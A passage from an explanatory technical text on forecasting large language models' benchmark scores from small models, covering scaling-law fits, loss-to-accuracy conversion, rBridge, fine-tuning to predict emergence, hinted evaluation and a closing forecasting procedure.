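Predicting accuracy in one step can work if the small models already score above chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. In tests on models with up to 17 billion parameters, direct forecasts extrapolated better than two-step ones, whose errors compound. This seems to contradict Bhagia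 and colleagues, but the two groups used different formulas. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only models that scored above chance.

Other researchers have changed the shape of the curve. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to log odds adjusted for guessing, much like the adjustment Kearns used. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network trained on saved copies of open models. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse with scale, so no single formula fits them all. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance by separating ability from question difficulty, as exam designers do. But if every small model scores at chance because it can't use letters, the letter scores alone don't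 contain the information a forecast needs, whatever curve the forecaster fits to them.

Loss forecasts can be very accurate. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, part of the Delphi family of open models, describes a forecast registered before training that predicted the largest model's loss within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the training run itself. Converting loss to accuracy was harder because the smaller Delphi models scored at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that the Delphi team therefore fitted that step on models from outside the family. This assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both groups, which might not hold if one group was trained more on the test's format.

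In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) show why that assumption is risky. They trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions, and the models' scores on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard differed at equal compute. Open models with similar average losses on benchmark texts also had different scores. Weighting the tokens by how well they predicted benchmark scores reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001, a typical error of around 3 percentage points.

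### Test suites for small models

Developers often need to know only which of several training mixtures is best, which doesn't require forecasting an exact score. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built two test suites. Base Easy measures bits per byte on correct or human-written answers and is meant for models below about 1 billion parameters. Base Main uses ordinary scores for larger models.

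They chose the tests for each suite by looking at 25 small models and 70 open ones, with training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. They also compared the differences between models with the fluctuations between saved copies of the same model. They dropped BoolQ, for example, because models tended to switch between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no".

The developers trained each 30-million-parameter trial model on a different mixture of texts. They then used the models' results on Base Easy to fit an equation for each task, predicting bits per byte from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average.

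#### Predicting reasoning from a small model

On reasoning tasks, results depend heavily on which text is scored. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on up to 3.75 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, tended to fall as training continued, while larger models improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, instead measures the probability the small model assigns to a frontier model's written solution. It gives more weight to tokens to which the frontier model assigned higher probability, so that a key calculation counts for more than a line break.

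The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when different measurements of the small model were used to predict larger models' scores on six benchmarks.

| Measurement of the 1-billion model | Error for 13 billion | Error for 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Probability of the right answer | 302.6 | 21.8 |
| Log probability of the benchmark's own answer | 5.2 | 3.3 |
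| Log probability of the frontier model's reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same with weighted tokens (rBridge) | 1.4 | 1.5 |

An error of 302.6 points is possible because the fitted curves could go above 100% or below zero. Scoring the right answer therefore does not guarantee a good forecast. Nearly all the improvement comes from scoring the reasoning, and the weighting adds very little. Koh and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works better because it is more like the text the small model was trained on.

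These errors understate the difficulty of forecasting from small models alone, because Koh and colleagues fitted each curve using the large model's scores at other points in its training. In another test, they fitted the relationship between 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on one training dataset and applied it to models trained on a different one. The forecast for GSM8K was 8.2% and the actual score was 8.3%, but the forecast for CommonsenseQA was 54.3% and the actual score was 44.6%.

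They also used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. This ranking put 80.8% of dataset pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is enough to discard the worst datasets, but may not be enough to identify the best one.

### Making a task easier until small models succeed

#### Fine-tuning to predict emergence

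Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models would rise above chance, using only models that had not yet done so. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and fine-tuned them on different amounts of practice material for each benchmark. More practice moved the jump to weaker copies. They described the scores with a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

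L is the model's training loss, B is the score before the jump, and A is the rate of improvement after it. E is the *point of emergence*, the loss at which scores start to rise. The researchers modeled how E depends on n, the number of practice examples:

E(n) = C + q × (log n)^α

To forecast when a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning, they fitted all the constants together and then reduced n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

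On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of grammatical judgment), the forecasts were within 0.1 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) of the true point. For MMLU and GSM8K, the forecasts worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point, while CommonsenseQA and CoLA required about half.

An error of 0.1 nats can still mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted a jump at a loss about 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The forecast hasn't been checked because no larger LLaMA 2 model exists.

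This method suits tests with demanding formats because the practice can teach the format along with the task. The researchers don't know how much of the shift comes from bringing out existing ability. The forecast can be useful either way, but it applies only to future models with similar training. If the developer adds questions answered by letter to the training text, the jump may come much earlier.

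#### Hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make problems easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole solution with some words hidden. On GSM8K, Delphi models scored close to zero until about 10²² operations of training compute. With half the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scored above 7%.

Accuracy rose smoothly with both the hint and the training compute, so the researchers fitted one curve to both. Leaving out its floor and ceiling, the curve is:

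accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. If β₂ is three times β₁, one unit of help has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast of a large model's ordinary score.

The study's best forecasts for Delphi used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token the small model picks. With these hints, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations were enough to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

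The comparison favors hints somewhat, because the researchers left out benchmarks on which every model in a family already scored above zero, where ordinary curves have more usable data. Forecasts with hints also needed repeated training runs. For Delphi, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with several runs at most model sizes and 10.2 points with only the original runs.

A model also needs some skill to use a hint. Delphi models below 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when given a complete solution with only the final answer removed. A hint about the content is also unlikely to help a model that can't connect an answer to its letter, and practice would probably help it more.

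### What small-model forecasts leave out

Scores from a less demanding format can be used to forecast a model's knowledge, but a user may need to forecast something else. In the five-model example, the straight line through the less demanding scores predicts the fourth model's knowledge exactly, at 70%, but the model scores only 52% when it answers with letters. Anyone who needs it to answer that way would overestimate its score by 18 points.

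Format skill therefore needs its own forecast, which can start from values of s measured on questions that give away the answer. In the example, a straight line through the first three values of s gives 0.2 for the fifth model. With a correct forecast of k = 0.7, the predicted letter score is 35.5%. If the fifth model handles letters perfectly, it will score 77.5%. Small-model results alone can't narrow this range much, because the skill may arrive suddenly and depends on the training text. A practice trial can at least show whether the small models could use letters after a little training.

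Rankings can also change with scale. Suppose training mixture X contains many exam questions and mixture Y contains more facts. A small model trained on X has k = 0.4 and s = 0.5, while one trained on Y has k = 0.45 and s = 0.1. When the models answer with letters, X leads by 40% to 28%. At a larger size, s is 0.95 for both, and k is 0.70 for X and 0.78 for Y. Y then leads by 81% to 75%. In the less demanding format, Y would have led at the small size too. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of the main stage of pretraining partly because its large effect on test scores can obscure comparisons between other sources.

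When models score near zero, there may be no single correct way to rank them. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They ranked the models by average accuracy and by the share of questions each model solved at least once in k attempts. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 with five attempts but only 0.05 with fifty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

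Later training and tools can raise a score well above a forecast for the base model, as the elicitation results for frontier models show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) partly addresses this by forecasting the best performance models can attain with a given amount of compute instead of the average.

### A procedure for forecasters with only small models

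1. State the format, further training and tools to which the forecast should apply.
2. Test the small models in both a less demanding format and the target format. Use several training runs and enough questions to tell a low score from zero, and adjust for guessing.
3. If accuracy in the less demanding format is above chance, forecast the task loss and convert it to accuracy. Check the method by leaving out the largest available model and predicting its score.
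4. If the task requires written reasoning and the small models score close to zero, measure the probability they give to sound solutions, or test them with hints.
5. Estimate format skill with questions that give away the answer. If it is low, let the models practice the format on other questions and see how far their scores rise.
6. Report one forecast for a large model that has mastered the format and another that extends the small models' format skill. For the fifth model in the example, these are 77.5% and 35.5%.
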